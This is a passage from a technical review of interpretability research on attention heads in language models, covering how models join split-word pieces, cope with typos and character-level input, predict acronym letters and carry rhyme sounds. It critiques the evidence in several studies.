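| GPT2-XL | Learned | 48 | 2.3% | 7 | 17 |

Every rotary model joins two pieces by Layer 3, while every model with learned positions joins them at Layer 5 or later. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest model in the table, Pythia-410M, is among the earliest to do so.

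The tokenizer is harder to rule out. All five models with learned positions use GPT-2's tokenizer, and GPT-J is the only rotary model that does. The comparison between GPT-J and GPT-Neo is therefore important, because they share a tokenizer and training data. Patching after Layer 1 closed 82.8% of the gap in one and 4.0% in the other. But GPT-J is also much larger, so even this isn't a clean comparison.

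The split also holds for the number of layers but not for the proportion of the network's depth. Pythia-1B reaches 80% at Layer 3 of 16, proportionally later than GPT2-XL at Layer 7 of 48.

### Why position might matter

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a rotary head can pick out the previous token in a single step, while a model with learned positions first has to compute which token is adjacent. They say they haven't tested this.

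The first half is plausible. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, prove that a rotary head can put as much of its attention as required on the previous token, whatever the tokens are, up to any fixed text length. Apart from the usual scaling, the score is

$$s_{ij} = q_i^{\mathsf T} R^{\,j-i} k_j$$

where $R$ rotates pairs of numbers in the vector, each pair at its own speed. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token. If all keys are the same and the query is that key turned by one step, a single fast pair gives a score of $A\cos(d-1)$ for a token $d$ places back. With $A = 10$ and a text of four tokens, the head at the last token does this:

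| Distance back | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 5.40 | 0.010 |
| 1 (previous token) | 10.00 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 5.40 | 0.010 |
| 3 | −4.16 | 0.000 |

In a longer text, a token seven places back would score 9.60, because the rotation would be almost a full turn. Combining pairs that turn at different speeds avoids this. Barbero and colleagues found a previous-token head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that relies mainly on the fastest rotations, much as in their proof.

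The second half of the explanation is less secure. Kamoda and colleagues showed that first-layer heads in the smallest GPT-2 already favour nearby tokens and likely partners, so "iens" can receive some information from " sap" from the start. But favouring the last few tokens is less precise than selecting the previous one, and GPT-2's sharpest previous-token heads come several layers later. A need for that extra precision could explain the delay in the slower models.

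BLOOM complicates the explanation further, because its ALiBi encoding also gives heads direct access to distance, yet it doesn't join four-piece words until Layer 17, as late as GPT2-XL. Busigin and Pinter suggest that ALiBi marks position less sharply. Its penalty grows with distance, so position alone always favours the current token over the previous one, and a joining head would have to overcome that with information about the tokens. One BLOOM model can't settle this. A more direct test would be to train models that differ only in their position encoding and compare their joining layers.

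### Words in context and words without a token

The patching experiments used isolated words, so Busigin and Pinter also checked whether early layers predict success in ordinary sentences. They took the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, averaged the streams at the last piece within each group, and used the difference between the averages as a direction:

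$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}\rVert}$$

A word's position along $\hat d$ at Layer 2 of Llama2-7B separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words. The direction computed from isolated words scored 0.91 on different words in Wikipedia sentences. It may transfer so well because the last piece hasn't yet absorbed much context by that layer. Leaving out the middle 60% of words makes the task easier than predicting success for an arbitrary word.

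Canonicity is a narrow definition of success. It compares the model's representation of the split word with its own vector for the single token, so a model that captured the word's meaning in a different vector would get a low score. The heads that Busigin and Pinter identified are the ones that help reproduce the single-token vector. Other heads could help the model represent the word's meaning in a different way.

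Artificial splits are also unusual input, though models cope with them fairly well. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) randomly re-split the text of standard benchmarks and found that Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1 87.7% and OLMo-2 73.1%. These results may not hold outside English, the only language Busigin and Pinter studied. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that robustness varies by language.

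The most important gap concerns words that the tokenizer always splits, such as rare words, technical terms and many names. The project page for *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* gives the example of "northeastern", which can become "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It has no single-token form to compare with, so its canonicity is undefined. Busigin and Pinter leave open whether their mechanism applies to such words.

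Kaplan and colleagues found indirect evidence that models build usable vectors for many words that are split into pieces. They took the stream at the last piece of words that Llama2-7B always splits, converted it into new vocabulary entries, and left the rest of the model unchanged apart from a brief training run to refine those entries. On Wikipedia text, next-token accuracy was 51.9% with the expanded vocabulary and 52.2% with the original one. Accuracy was 47.3% when they built the new entries by averaging the embeddings of the pieces. The vector at the last piece therefore contains information about the word that this average lacks. However, they only added words that the model could already repeat from that vector, and the experiment doesn't show which heads helped build it.

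## Text split into single characters and misspelled text

Researchers can split a word into letters, so that "France" enters the model as six tokens, or misspell it, so that the tokenizer produces unfamiliar pieces. In both cases, the heads have to do more joining than usual. Single-character input also makes it harder to distinguish joining pieces from carrying letters, because a joining head can send the identity of an earlier token, and here that token may be a letter such as "F". A head could therefore move letters in this setting without doing so in ordinary text.

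### How well models cope

Models handle single-character input well, although their training included almost none of it. *Broken Tokens?* found that, across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B 62.0%. Splitting the input into characters even helped Llama with some spelling tasks, such as counting a letter in a word, where its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. But its score on CUTE, a benchmark of character-level tasks, fell from 68.0 to 52.7. Access to the letters may not make up for the difficulty of processing the whole question one character at a time.

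Two further tests on Llama-3.1-8B suggest that models process unusual splits much as they process typos. The instruction-tuned version repeated unusually split words correctly 92.0% of the time. But when it was given a word with a real typo and a correctly spelled word with an unusual split, it identified the misspelled one only 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The version without instruction tuning repeated words about as well, but it responded to prompts split into single characters with misspelled nonsense, as if continuing a text full of typos.

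### Rebuilding words from letters

Zhipeng Yang and colleagues looked for the process behind this robustness in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They propose that models first rebuild the usual tokens from the characters and then work with those. To measure this, they compared the residual stream at each character with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary and kept the five best matches. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens that the text would normally contain and $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$ is the set of all matches at layer $\ell$, the recovery score is

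$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

For example, "What is natural gas" normally has four tokens. If the matches at some layer include "is", "natural" and "gas" but not "What", the score is 75%.

On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the results were:

| Model | Usual accuracy | Accuracy with single characters | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
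| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

The layer at which a model recovers tokens seems to matter more than its highest recovery score, which doesn't explain the differences in accuracy loss between models. Qwen's highest score is lower than Llama's, yet Qwen lost 2.3 points of accuracy and Llama lost 35.8. Gemma recovered most tokens in its early layers, while Llama recovered about a quarter of them early and most of the others much later. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more tokens early and lost less accuracy. But Mistral-7B lost 58.4 points even though its recovery curve resembled that of Qwen2.5-7B.

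Yang and colleagues then tested whether the models use the recovered words. At the positions of each word's characters, they removed the direction that represents the word's usual token, much as MW and JB did with first-letter directions in GPT-J. They did this at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers and hardly at all when they started late, which suggests that the models use the recovered words soon after rebuilding them. But starting earlier also changes more layers, which could partly explain the larger drop. They don't report a comparison with removing unrelated directions, which would have helped rule this out.

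### Blocking attention within a word

To rebuild "France", the model has to combine information from six positions, and only attention can do that. Yang and colleagues therefore blocked attention among the characters of the same word by setting the relevant scores to minus infinity before the softmax:

$$A^{(\ell,h)}_{jk} \leftarrow -\infty \quad \text{for all } j, k \text{ in the same word}$$

Attention between characters of the same word was blocked, but each character could still attend to the characters of other words. Blocking from an early layer through the last layer lowered accuracy substantially, while starting the block later reduced accuracy much less. Blocking this attention in only the first five layers also lowered the recovery score in all three models, so early attention within words contributes to recovery.

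In one example, a model received "What is the capital of France?" as single characters and gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. When attention was blocked only among the letters of "France", the probability of "Paris" fell to 0.18, followed by "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still predicted a capital, but it had mostly lost the information about which country the question named.

This is good causal evidence that attention within a word matters, but it isn't evidence for specialised heads. The block covers every head in a layer, so the result would be the same whether one head gathered the letters or all of them shared the work. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they haven't identified the heads responsible. Taken literally, their formula also stops each character from attending to itself, which might account for some of the damage. Applying the block to one head at a time,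 while letting each character attend to itself, would show whether particular heads do most of the gathering.

### Scrambled words and "form-sensitive" heads

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked at individual heads in their paper *Word Form Matters*. They studied typoglycemia, the ability to read words whose inner letters are out of order, in Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They chose words of at least ten letters that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, left the first and last letters in place, and shuffled a run of consecutive letters between them. The scramble ratio is the share of inner letters they shuffled. "Relationship" has ten inner letters, so shuffling five of them to get "relatinioshp" gives a ratio of 0.5.

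They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between the stream at the last piece of the scrambled word and the stream at the original token, a measure close to Busigin and Pinter's canonicity. By the final layer, similarity was nearly perfect at a ratio of 0.25 but only about 0.5 when all the inner letters were shuffled. Replacing some or all of the surrounding words with underscores made little difference.

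To find the heads involved, Wei and colleagues measured how much attention the last piece of a word gives to all the word's pieces, including itself. They call heads with consistently high values form-sensitive. In the 1B model, heads 2 and 3 in the lowest layer had high values only when the word was scrambled. Heads 14, 24 and 25 in the final layer had high values at every scramble ratio, including zero.

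The final-layer heads are poor candidates for joining. At a ratio of zero, the word is a single token, so this measure can capture only the token's attention to itself. Heads 2 and 3 are better candidates, but scrambling also breaks a word into more pieces, which raises the total attention to the word even if each piece receives no more than any other token. If a head spread its attention evenly over 40 tokens, a word in one piece would receive 0.025 and a word in four pieces would receive 0.1. The same effect might explain why total attention to the word rose with the scramble ratio in every layer.

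The only evidence for form-sensitive heads is their attention weights. Wei and colleagues didn't ablate or patch the heads or examine what they copy, so the name describes only which tokens they attend to.

### Typo heads

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, combined a search for heads with ablation. They tested ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers kept only definitions that the model answered correctly before any typos were added, then inserted a random letter or digit into an important word, turning "young" into "youneg".

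A typo usually changes the number of tokens as well as the spelling. "Young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". Tsuji and colleagues therefore made a control version of each definition with the correct spelling but the same number of tokens as the misspelled version. For example, they split "young" into "y" and "oung".

They scored each head by how concentrated its attention is. For a token that can attend to $m$ positions with weights $P$, the score is

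$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, U_m)}{\log_2 m}$$

where $U_m$ gives every position the same weight and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $P$ is from it. With four positions, the score is 1 if all the attention goes to one of them, 0.5 if two share it equally and 0 if all four do. After combining the scores over tokens and prompts, they computed

$$\Delta_h = s_h^{\text{typo}} - \max\big(s_h^{\text{clean}},\, s_h^{\text{split}}\big)$$

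and called the 1.5% of heads with the largest values, positive or negative, typo heads.

The most negative values were about ten times as large in magnitude as the most positive ones. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that typo heads help fix typos by attending broadly to the context instead of focusing on specific tokens.

But the control doesn't work for negative values. Suppose a head's attention is less concentrated whenever a word is split into extra pieces, and it scores 0.50 on clean text and 0.40 on both the split and the misspelled versions. The formula gives 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, which marks it as a typo head even though it responds the same way to typos and to correctly spelled pieces. For negative values, the comparison should use the smaller of the two control scores, which would give zero here. Some of the typo heads may therefore respond to the number of pieces rather than the misspelling.

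### What removing typo heads did

Ablation gives little evidence that these heads specialise in typos. For six of the models, the table shows accuracy on clean definitions, then on definitions with one typo.

| Model | No ablation | Random heads ablated | Typo heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
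| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 0.88 | 0.46 / 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.39 / 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.10 / 0.09 |

In the two larger Gemma models, ablating random heads did more damage than ablating typo heads. In Qwen 2.5 3B, ablating typo heads did far more damage than ablating random ones, but it did as much damage on clean text as on text with typos. In the four models not shown, accuracy fell to 18% or less whichever set of heads Tsuji and colleagues ablated, so the comparison is uninformative for those models.

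Removing the typo heads lowered accuracy more on clean text than on misspelled text in nine of the ten models, the opposite of what we would expect if the heads specialised in typos. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, where accuracy fell by 0.12 on misspelled text and 0.11 on clean text. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that typo heads also help the model understand context in general. They ran each experiment only once, and a random set of heads can easily include one that the whole model depends on, so small differences from the random baseline mean little.

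They also looked for typo neurons, the 0.5% of MLP neurons whose activation rises most in response to typos compared with both controls. Every model had many in its middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers. Ablating typo neurons had a clearer effect than ablating random neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on misspelled text fell from 0.86 to 0.73 when typo neurons were ablated, but was 0.87 when random neurons were ablated. Ablating typo neurons reduced accuracy on clean text even more, from 1.00 to 0.84.

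A head can also respond strongly to typos because they disrupt its normal function. Tsuji and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 2 9B that normally tracks sentence boundaries and that typos seem to disrupt. Their method can't distinguish such heads from those that help repair the misspelled word.

### One head in a small model

An informal experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, by a newcomer to interpretability research, found stronger evidence that a single head, head 3 in the first layer, moved information between the pieces of a split word. The model could normally explain that "comptuer" meant a computer, but with the head's output set to zero, it replied that the word was a verb meaning to be part of something. The ablation had no noticeable effect on text without typos.

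The experimenter then built prompts in which the model would either correct a misspelled word or repeat it, and measured the logit difference between the two answers. Only head 3 had a large effect when ablated alone. An earlier version of the test, which measured prediction error over whole sentences, had also pointed to several other heads. Those heads may have helped with other parts of the prediction, such as repeated words.

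Head 3 in the lowest layer is also one of the two heads that Wei and colleagues singled out in the instruction-tuned version of this model, if both projects number heads from zero. Wei and colleagues identified it by its attention to scrambled words, while it stood out in the ablation experiment for its effect on the answer. Because the methods differ, the two results together make it a much better candidate than either does alone.

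The experiment is limited to one small model, and its systematic test used only typos that swap a word's first two letters. The test included only words that the model corrected successfully, and gave almost no helpful context. Ablating heads one at a time can also miss heads that compensate for each other. Most importantly, the experiment lacks a control with correctly spelled words split into several pieces, like "y" and "oung". If removing head 3 damages the model's handling of those words just as much, the head joins pieces in general, and typo correction is only one of the tasks that depend on it.

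The head may copy letters rather than the identity of the previous piece. Applying the logit lens to its output rarely gave the previous piece, which should have appeared often if the head sent that piece's identity. Most of the top predictions began with the letter that ended the previous piece. At "uer" in "com", "pt", "uer", those would be tokens beginning with "t". This is only a hint, because the experimenter inspected the samples by eye and many tokens begin with common letters such as "t" anyway. The logit lens is also least reliable this far from the model's output.

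### Repair without a particular head

Garg and Beck (2026) argue in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* that recovery from damaged input doesn't depend on any single specialised head. They shuffled letters inside words, among other kinds of damage, in prompts for five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, then restored the clean residual stream at different positions. Restoring the damaged positions had the largest effect in early layers, while the undamaged positions mattered more in later layers. The results are consistent with early repair within words, but they can't show which heads move the information.

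Their claim about heads comes from a much simpler model, which continues number sequences and has no MLPs. Removing four, six or all eight heads from a single layer left the model's accuracy, averaged over the layers tested, close to normal. That average could hide one essential layer. If removing the heads from one layer of a ten-layer model cut accuracy from 100% to zero, and removing them from any other layer had no effect, the average would still be 90%. The result is also weak evidence about typo correction, because the model received each number as a single token and its heads had no words to rebuild.

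### Comparing the evidence for specialisation

The four studies that concern words provide different parts of the evidence needed to identify a specialised head:

| Study | Consistent reading pattern | Identifiable content | Selective causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Not measured for single heads | Whole words in the residual stream, not in a head's output | Strong effect, but from blocking all heads in a layer |
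| Tsuji and colleagues | Attention spreads out, though extra pieces may explain it | Not tested | Damage to clean text is usually as large or larger |
| Wei and colleagues | High attention within scrambled words | Not tested | Not tested |
| Single-head experiment | Reads from earlier pieces of a word | A possible trace of the previous piece's last letter | Typo correction fails, clean text is unaffected |

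Only the single-head experiment has some evidence in all three columns, and it is the smallest and least controlled. Its results don't necessarily conflict with those of Tsuji and colleagues, who removed several heads at once and chose them by how widely they spread their attention. That selection could easily miss a head that attends narrowly to the previous piece. In the smallest Llama model, ablating the typo heads reduced accuracy to zero even on clean text, so it couldn't have revealed a selective effect.

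## Heads that carry first letters and rhyme sounds to the next-word prediction

To continue "The Cane Knee Lender (CK" correctly with "L", a model needs only the first letter of "Lender". To find a rhyme for "clean", it needs the word's sound but not its meaning. In both tasks, researchers have found single heads with large effects and have some idea of what information those heads send.

### An acronym circuit in GPT-2 Small

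The most detailed account of such heads is *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* by García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024). They studied GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, which is tiny by current standards.

The 800 prompts were built from random nouns. Each noun had two tokens, the first containing only a space and the capital letter, and each acronym had three single-letter tokens. For example, the model received "The", " C", "ane", " K", "nee", " L", "ender", " (", "C", "K" and had to predict "L". GPT-2 is unlikely to have memorised acronyms for combinations as unusual as "Cane Knee Lender". On average, the correct letter's logit was 2.22 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong capital, which makes the correct letter about nine times as likely ($e^{2.22} \approx 9.2$).

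To find the heads responsible, they copied activations from corrupted prompts into the normal run and measured how far this difference fell. They used three kinds of corruption, shown here for the third letter:

| What changes | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The Cane Knee Lender (CK |
| The current word | The Cane Knee Tandem (CK |
| The previous words | The Ego Icy Lender (CK |
| The previous letters | The Cane Knee Lender (BJ |

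Changing the current word lowered the logit difference the most. In the early layers, patching the residual stream at " L" lowered it by up to 5. From layer 8 onward, patching the last position lowered it instead, so the information about the letter moved from " L" to the last position. Patching the MLPs had little effect, which makes sense for a task that mostly requires copying.

The circuit consists of eight heads, about 5% of the total. In the usual notation, 8.11 is head 11 of layer 8, counting from 0.

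- The letter mover heads (8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4) read from the initial of the current word and raise the score of the same letter at the end of the prompt.
- The fuzzy previous-token heads (1.0, 2.2 and 4.11) pass information about one word's initial to the initial of the next word. They have to be fuzzy because the token just before " K" is "ane", not " C".
- Head 5.8 carries that information on to the letters of the acronym. Two of the letter movers, 8.11 and 10.10, help with this as well.

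### One acronym, step by step

At the opening bracket in "The Cane Knee Lender (", the model has no earlier letters to use, so the letter movers find the first word by its position. They read from " C" and raise the score of "C".

The model has now written "C" and must next predict the second letter. The letter movers read mainly from " K". They can find the next word from the "C" at the current position, which shows how far the acronym has got, and from a weaker signal that the previous-token heads leave at " K", which records that the word before it began with C. The letter movers then raise the score of "K", and the same process at the next position gives "L".

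García-Carrasco and colleagues regard these as two routes to the same information. Corrupting the letters already written did more damage than corrupting the earlier words, so the first route matters more. The two routes could also work together, though the patching results don't settle this. The "C" at the current position would match the record of C at " K", much as an induction head finds the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one.

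The researchers had clearer evidence of what the letter movers copy, because they could read it from the weights. They multiplied the embedding of each capital letter by a head's value and output matrices, then applied the unembedding matrix. If a head copies letters, each letter should raise its own score most. This pattern was faint for head 8.11 alone, even though 8.11 has the largest effect of any single head. The pattern was clear when they summed over all four letter movers, but only when the input letter had a space in front of it, as the initials in the prompts do.

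### How the heads find the first word

Swapping GPT-2's position vectors for the first and third initials barely changed where the letter-mover heads attended, which suggests that their position signal comes mostly from elsewhere.

The position signal seems to come from attention to the start-of-text token. Since a token can only attend to itself and earlier tokens, early tokens have fewer tokens to attend to and tend to give the start token more attention. In a head that spreads its attention evenly, the start token would get 1/3 of the attention at the first initial, 1/5 at the second and 1/7 at the third. A later head could estimate a token's position from how much of the start token's vector reached it.

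García-Carrasco and colleagues tested this by swapping the first and third initials' attention to the start token, in the heads where the swap did measurable damage. This alone considerably changed where head 8.11 attended from the opening bracket. When they also swapped the position vectors, the average prediction for the first letter changed from the first word's initial to the third's. Swapping had much less effect on the second and third letters, when the model also has the letters already written. Swaps between neighbouring words had almost no effect, perhaps because their initials' attention to the start token is too similar.

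### What the eight heads can do alone

The researchers then ablated every head and restored the circuit one head at a time. With all heads ablated, the model preferred a wrong letter. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2. With all eight circuit heads restored, performance was equal to the full model's or slightly better.

This is strong evidence that the eight heads supply the letters, but it doesn't show they could produce acronyms on their own. The ablated heads still contributed their average output over the 800 prompts. All the prompts have the same layout, so those averages would preserve any signal that the text is an acronym or that a word begins at a certain position. Only information that differs between prompts, such as the words' first letters, had to pass through the circuit.

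### The same heads in other tasks

Several of the "letter mover" heads also appear in the circuits that researchers have traced for other tasks in GPT-2 Small, although the name suggests that they specialise in letters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists the published circuits for two tasks described earlier: naming the person who receives the drink, and completing a year with a later one.

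| Head | Role in acronyms | Role in another task |
|---|---|---|
| 8.11 | Letter mover | Reads the starting year |
| 9.9 | Letter mover | Copies the recipient's name |
| 5.8 | Links words to the acronym | Induction head in the name task |
| 2.2, 4.11 | Fuzzy previous-token heads | Previous-token heads in the name task |
| 1.0, 10.10, 11.4 | One previous-token head, two letter movers | Not in either circuit |

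Five of the eight heads play a similar role in at least one of these tasks. The most important letter mover also retrieves a two-digit year, and another copies "Mary". These heads might be better described as copying a relevant token, which in an acronym prompt is a letter.

Haklay and colleagues also partly checked how García-Carrasco and colleagues grouped the heads. They measured how similar two heads are by swapping their weights and seeing how much the model's predictions changed. They then scored groupings with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads resemble others in their own group more than those outside it. The original three groups scored 0.16, while random groupings averaged −0.18. Groupings from an automated research agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 averaged −0.02, but the best one scored 0.30. The original grouping is therefore better than chance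 but not clearly the best. The agent was given the eight heads, so its results don't independently confirm that they are the right ones.

The acronym result is also limited as evidence about letters inside tokens, because the initials in these prompts are tokens of their own. The letter movers have to treat " K" and "K" as the same letter, but they don't have to extract a K from a longer token. Of the 6,775 common nouns that García-Carrasco and colleagues started with, only 381 split in the required way, so in most ordinary phrases the initial would be part of a longer token.

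### Initials inside longer tokens

A head in another model seems to handle that case. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that turn an item in a series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "A" into "B". To see what the strongest such head in Pythia-1.4B does in ordinary text, they searched 128 random 512-token passages for places where removing its direct contribution lowered the correct token's logit more than removing any other head's did.

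Many of these places involved a series, as expected, but some involved an acronym. In one, the head read mainly from the token "Defense" when the correct next token was "OSD". In another, the text "Generalized Single Step Single Solve (" continued with "GS". Here the letter is inside a whole-word token, and the head affects the prediction in natural text, not only in purpose-built prompts. But Gould and colleagues identified acronym cases by checking whether the acronym's last letter matched the first letter of the token with the most attention. They didn't show that the head's output encodes that letter. The head is also clearly polysemantic, since extending a series and abbreviating a name are different tasks.

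A more systematic search comes from Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They looked for heads whose weights turn a word into its first letter, using only words that are single tokens, so the letter was always hidden. For each head they computed

$$M = E\, W_V W_O\, W_U$$

where $E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The row of $M$ for "apple" contains the amount by which the head would raise or lower every token in the vocabulary if it read only the embedding of "apple". If $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of pairs of a word $s$ and its first letter $t$, the head's score is the share of pairs in which the letter is among the $k$ highest entries in the word's row:

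$$\phi = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,t)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\big[\,t \in \text{top}_k(M_s)\,\big]$$

They used $k = 10$ for the Pythia models and 25 for Llama 3.1, and counted a head as implementing the relation if it scored at least 15%.

A head with a high score uses its own matrices to extract the letter from the embedding as it copies, so it doesn't need an MLP to look up the letter beforehand. This is plausible because GPT-J's embeddings have a direction for each first letter, which a single matrix could pick out.

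The scores also predicted what heads did when the model ran. Elhelo and Geva gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "This is a document about" followed by a word, and checked whether each head's output at that word promoted the word's first letter. The correlation between this effect and the score from the weights was 0.90 when the head could attend only to the word, and 0.78 when it could attend to the whole sentence. For last letters, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.36.

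They then removed the highest-scoring heads from Pythia-12B and asked it for the first letters of words:

| Condition | First-letter task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No heads removed | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| First-letter heads removed | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Random heads removed | 0.87 | Not tested |

Removing the first-letter heads lowered accuracy by 0.57 on first letters and by 0.17 on the other tasks, so the effect is fairly selective. But the procedure could remove up to 150 heads, so the result supports the idea that a large group of heads together matters for first letters, rather than a single head.

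A head can also score well even if its output doesn't depend on the word. Suppose a head raises the same ten letters after every word. If words began with each letter equally often, the correct letter would be among the head's top ten for 10/26 of them, giving a score of 38%, far above the cut-off. Removing such heads could also damage performance on the first-letter task, because the model has to answer with a letter. One could rule this out by checking whether a head raises the correct letter above the other 25, as the analysis of GPT-2's letter movers did.

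### The sound of a word in Llama 3.2

Spelling alone doesn't determine whether words rhyme, since "great" rhymes with "late" but not with "heat". McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, looked for information about pronunciation in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained a linear probe to predict which of 44 English phonemes (the speech sounds that distinguish words) a word contains, based on its embedding.

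The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for a probe trained on random vectors. The 42% is surprisingly high because random vectors contain no information about sound. A probe can succeed with them only by memorising words from its training data or by guessing common sounds, which may also explain some of the 96%.

An intervention gives better evidence. Each row of the probe is a direction for one phoneme. Given a word with vowel direction $\xi$ and a different vowel direction $\mu$, McLaughlin and colleagues changed the word's embedding $e$ to

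$$e' = e + c(\mu - \xi)$$

and asked the model for words that rhyme with it. For "leet", they moved the embedding from the vowel in "leet" toward the one in "let". As they increased $c$, the model switched from rhymes with the first vowel to rhymes with the second. The directions don't act entirely independently, though. For "store", a small move toward the vowel in "let" made the model suggest words with an "ee" sound, which was neither the original vowel nor the target.

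### The phoneme mover head

To find how the sound reaches the prediction, McLaughlin and colleagues patched every head and MLP. The prompt was "Here are a few examples of words that rhyme with" followed by the word and a colon. They compared pairs of words that share no rhymes, such as "clean" and "track". The model's first choice was "keen" for "clean" and "back" for "track".

Head 13 of layer 12 had the largest effect. Its mean normalised logit difference was 0.48, on a scale where 1 means a single component accounts for the whole gap between the two answers. The next highest score was 0.19 and the average was 0.002. At the end of the prompt, this head attended to the word to be rhymed. McLaughlin and colleagues call it a phoneme mover head.

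Patching alone can't show that the head carries sound, since "clean" and "track" differ in meaning and spelling as well. The decoded outputs are more informative. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the head's output, they found tokens that sound like the target word, including some in other scripts:

| Word to rhyme | One of the head's top tokens |
|---|---|
| plush | An Arabic token pronounced "sh" |
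| clean | A Hindi token pronounced "een" |
| grab | A Japanese token pronounced "bu" |

These tokens share no letters with the English words, so copying the spelling couldn't explain them. The similarity in sound is loose, however, since "Bu" has the last consonant of "grab" but doesn't rhyme with it.

The geometry of the outputs also suggests that they encode sound. When McLaughlin and colleagues plotted the outputs for 2,000 words with one vowel sound each, words with the same vowel clustered together. The arrangement of the vowels partly matched the standard phonetic chart, which orders them by tongue position.

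The researchers also inspected 100 randomly chosen words by hand. They called a head's output coherent if at least five of its top ten tokens had sounds similar to the target rhyme, and they counted a run as a success if the model's own top ten included a correct rhyme. The output was coherent and the run succeeded in 55% of cases, while 25% had a coherent output but no correct rhyme. In 18%, both failed, and no run succeeded without a coherent output. (The published figures add up to 98%.)

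So among these words, the model succeeded only when the head's output was coherent, and sometimes failed even then. This fits the idea that later components depend on the head's signal. But the same pattern could arise even if the head played no role, because a model that lacks information about how a word sounds would produce both a poor signal and a poor rhyme.

### Two heads with the same attention pattern

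Heads 21 and 22 of layer 14 had nearly the same attention pattern as the phoneme mover head. When McLaughlin and colleagues set the outputs of all three to zero, the model stopped giving single-token rhymes. Instead, it wrote words in two tokens, the first usually a single letter. For "plush", it might write "l" and then "ush". Some, but not all, of these answers rhymed. Leaving any one of the three heads in place preserved the model's original ability.

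Removing the heads therefore damaged rhyming without abolishing it. The model may have rhymed "plush" with "lush" by a cruder method, keeping the end of the word's spelling and changing the beginning. That method would fail for "great" and "heat", which share an ending but don't rhyme, and this might explain the mixed results. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The result also means that the phoneme mover head isn't necessary for producing a rhyme, despite its score of 0.48. The other two heads may carry the same sound and compensate when it is removed. The two experiments also measure different things. Suppose the logit of "keen" is 4 higher than that of any wrong answer, and removing the head cuts this lead to 2. The model still answers "keen", so measuring only whether it produces a rhyme would miss the damage.

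McLaughlin and colleagues don't compare the effect of removing these heads with that of removing three random ones, or check whether the model can still do unrelated tasks without them. There is therefore better evidence for what the signal contains than for how selective it is. The patching score shows that head 13 is important for carrying sound in this prompt, but the head could copy other properties of words in other prompts.

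The larger Llama-3.1-8B also shows signs of having sound-related heads. Elhelo and Geva scored each head by how well its weights map a word to one that sounds the same. These scores correlated with the heads' actual outputs at 0.85, or 0.75 in context. But many such pairs are also spelled alike, and a correlation doesn't show that the model relies on these heads.

### A rhyme that decides where a head reads

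Claude 3.5 Haiku has a head that responds to rhyme differently. Luger and colleagues noticed it among the induction heads in HeadVis. In one poem, the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after an earlier "dream". The poem had no earlier "gleam", which an ordinary induction head would need.

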